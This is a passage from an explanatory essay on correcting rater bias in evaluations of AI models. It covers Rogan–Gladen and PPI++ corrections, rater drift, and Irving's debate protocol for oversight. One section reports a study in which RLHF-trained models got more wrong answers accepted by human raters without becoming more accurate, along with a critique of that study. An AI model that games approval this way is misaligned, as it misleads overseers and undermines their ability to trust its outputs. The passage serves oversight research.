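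The Rogan–Gladen formula is useful instead because it can still correct the ratings when the quality of the answers changes. Suppose a better AI model gives 80% good answers and the raters' error rates stay the same, so they still accept 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. They accept 0.9 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 80% of all answers, so their mean signed error is now zero. A laboratory that still subtracted the old bias of 10 points would report 70%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.80 − 0.40)/0.50 = 80%, which is correct.

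### When the answers or the raters change

That calculation works only if the raters' error rates stay the same. If the better model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so that the raters accept 60% of its bad answers instead of 40%, they accept 84% of all its answers. Correcting with the old error rates then gives 88%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 84%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how far wrong this can go. Two AI judges marked the answers that two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's:

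| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate expert samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse, and the true value was well outside its interval. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model before using a shared correction, but similar values of J don't guarantee a correct result. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction produced a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate. Using PPI++ for the shared correction doesn't avoid the problem,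 because the weight needed to remove the bias is then 1/J, which makes the method identical to Rogan–Gladen.

These judges were AIs, and human raters' error rates may vary less from model to model. But the same arithmetic applies to human raters, who also find some models' mistakes harder to see than others'.

If the laboratory knows how the mix of answers has changed, it can adjust the correction. Suppose the raters' bias is +1.1 on answers with code and +0.5 on the rest. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the average bias is +0.8. In a new set where 80% of the answers contain code, the bias to correct for is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.98. Angelopoulos and colleagues have a version of their method for this case, which requires the bias within each group to stay the same. Another version handles changes in the share of each class when the error rates within each class stay the same. They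 tested this second version on microscope images from 2014, using error rates from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images. Its interval contained the correct count, but the interval from the raw predictions did not.

Raters can also drift. If the four become stricter over several months and their bias falls from +0.8 to +0.5, the old correction makes the mean 0.3 too low. The laboratory can check for this by having them rescore the original 50 answers. With the occasion noise variance of 1 from the earlier example, the average change over 200 pairs of scores has a standard error of 0.1, small enough to detect a shift of 0.3. Raters who remember their old scores will hide some of the drift, so the expert should also score a few new answers in each period.

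### A model trained to win approval

Training on the raters' verdicts rewards whatever the raters accept, so it can change the errors in a particular direction, whereas drift and a new mix of answers are accidental. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes which survive such training will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with the help of a *reward model* that imitates their ratings. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. A panel of readers without time limits had decided the correct answers about the stories, and automatic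 tests checked the programs.

The researchers recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten. For each task, participants judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they saw. Nobody saw the same question twice. The researchers used the stories in two experiments, one with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other with one trained on general preferences between chatbots.

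| Task and reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests as reward | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became hardly any more accurate. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase there. Wen and colleagues also compared each rater's error rate before and after. It rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, and tests that counted people rather than verdicts gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The increase should therefore also occur in similar raters.

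Correcting the ratings with error rates measured before the training would have made them more misleading. Suppose 40% of programs are correct both before and after training, and raters always accept 80% of the correct ones and accept wrong ones at the rates in the table. Approval then rises from 50% to 61% even though the programs haven't improved. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the old error rates turns this into a rise from 40% to 62%.

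Later work has cast doubt on the cause of these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories off so early that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no story text. Training could therefore only teach the model to sound right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original experiment had found no improvement. When they used the shortened stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

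In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, the original researchers say that many companies also shorten texts in training. They left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. But their paper presented the training as standard practice and didn't mention either choice.

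The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they consider the underlying risk plausible. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people, but still good evidence that raters' error rates can change a great deal between two versions of one model. That is reason enough for the laboratory to draw a new expert sample after every round of training. The flawed set-up is also informative because developers face the same problem on tasks that people can't check, where the reward can't identify the right answer.

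Developers can also correct the verdicts before training on them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a preference model that accounts for how well annotators can judge each comparison, so that unreliable verdicts distort training less. In its test, the resulting reward gave more weight to factual accuracy. To use this method, a developer has to know where the annotators are unreliable.

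### Tasks that no expert can judge

Every correction so far needs an expert reference. For the AI safety tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, even experts can't supply a reliable one, so nobody can compute a signed error. One such task is judging how much we can learn about the safety of the next AI model from an experiment on the current one.

Statistical models can't solve this problem. According to *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), Egami and Shin have shown that the error rates of three or more AI readers can be worked out without known answers. Like the latent class models described earlier, their method assumes independent errors (here, given the true label and the item's features), so it can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

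An alternative is to measure bias on easier tasks and extrapolate, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose raters' bias is +0.2 on easy answers, +0.5 on harder ones and +0.8 on the hardest that experts can still judge. A straight line predicts +1.1 for the next level. If raters can no longer see mistakes at that level, the bias could be +3, and nobody could have detected this from the available data. Bowkis and colleagues make the same objection to training AI systems on easier tasks and trusting them on harder ones, because nobody can check whether the training generalises without being able to evaluate the harder task.

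They suggest two kinds of practice task with known answers: tasks that are hard for lay people but easy for specialists, and solved research problems whose solutions the AI system hasn't seen. A laboratory could estimate its raters' bias on the easier half of such tasks, use that to predict their bias on the harder half, and check whether the prediction holds. A failed prediction would be a good reason to stop extrapolating, but a successful one would be weaker evidence for extrapolating further, because tasks that no specialist can judge may differ from these in more than difficulty.

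Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI approaches the problem differently in the post on debate mentioned at the start. In a debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a human judge answers the questions that the dispute depends on.

The method has to work even though people are systematically wrong on some questions and nobody knows in advance which ones. Irving therefore assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution. In his modified debate, Alice defends the claim and Bob attacks it, and Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he likes, up to a fraction ε of the distribution. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

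Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may replace 100 answers. If Alice's argument depends on a single judgement, Bob replaces it and wins. If it depends on a majority of 300 separate judgements, he can replace only 100 of them, and her argument still holds.

This assumption says nothing about the size or direction of people's errors, so it is weaker than what a bias correction needs. It still has three difficulties:

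- **The distribution.** People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer towards exactly those questions. If half of the questions that reach the judge come from that 1%, the judge is wrong half the time. Irving points out that the questions asked in debates are at least observable, although the claim that people rarely err on them remains an assumption.
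- **Narrow topics.** A commenter on the post objects that the questions relevant to one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions. If only 80 of the 10,000 bear on Alice's claim, Bob can replace every one of them, and she can't win even when she is right.
- **The value of ε.** Another comment asks how anyone could verify ε without true answers. One reply is that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers to compare with. Another is to raise ε until the method stops making progress and then lower it a little, which chooses ε by what is practical rather than by how often people are wrong.

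The third difficulty again involves extrapolation. To show with 95% confidence that people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, a laboratory would need them to answer about 300 randomly chosen questions without error. It can run this test only on questions with known answers, and must then assume that the same limit holds for other questions.

Irving's approach nevertheless depends less on accurate extrapolation. A correction has to predict the bias on the new task accurately, because an error in either direction makes the corrected ratings wrong. Irving's approach needs only an upper limit on ε, so a cautious laboratory that finds 1% on checkable questions could design its debates to withstand 5%. With that larger margin, however, Alice loses more of the arguments in which she is right. Irving's protocol is still a theoretical proposal, and he is unsure how much of the result holds for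 debaters with limited computing power. Until someone tests it, a laboratory without an expert reference can use its measurements on easier tasks as a warning about its raters, but it shouldn't subtract them from ratings on other tasks.
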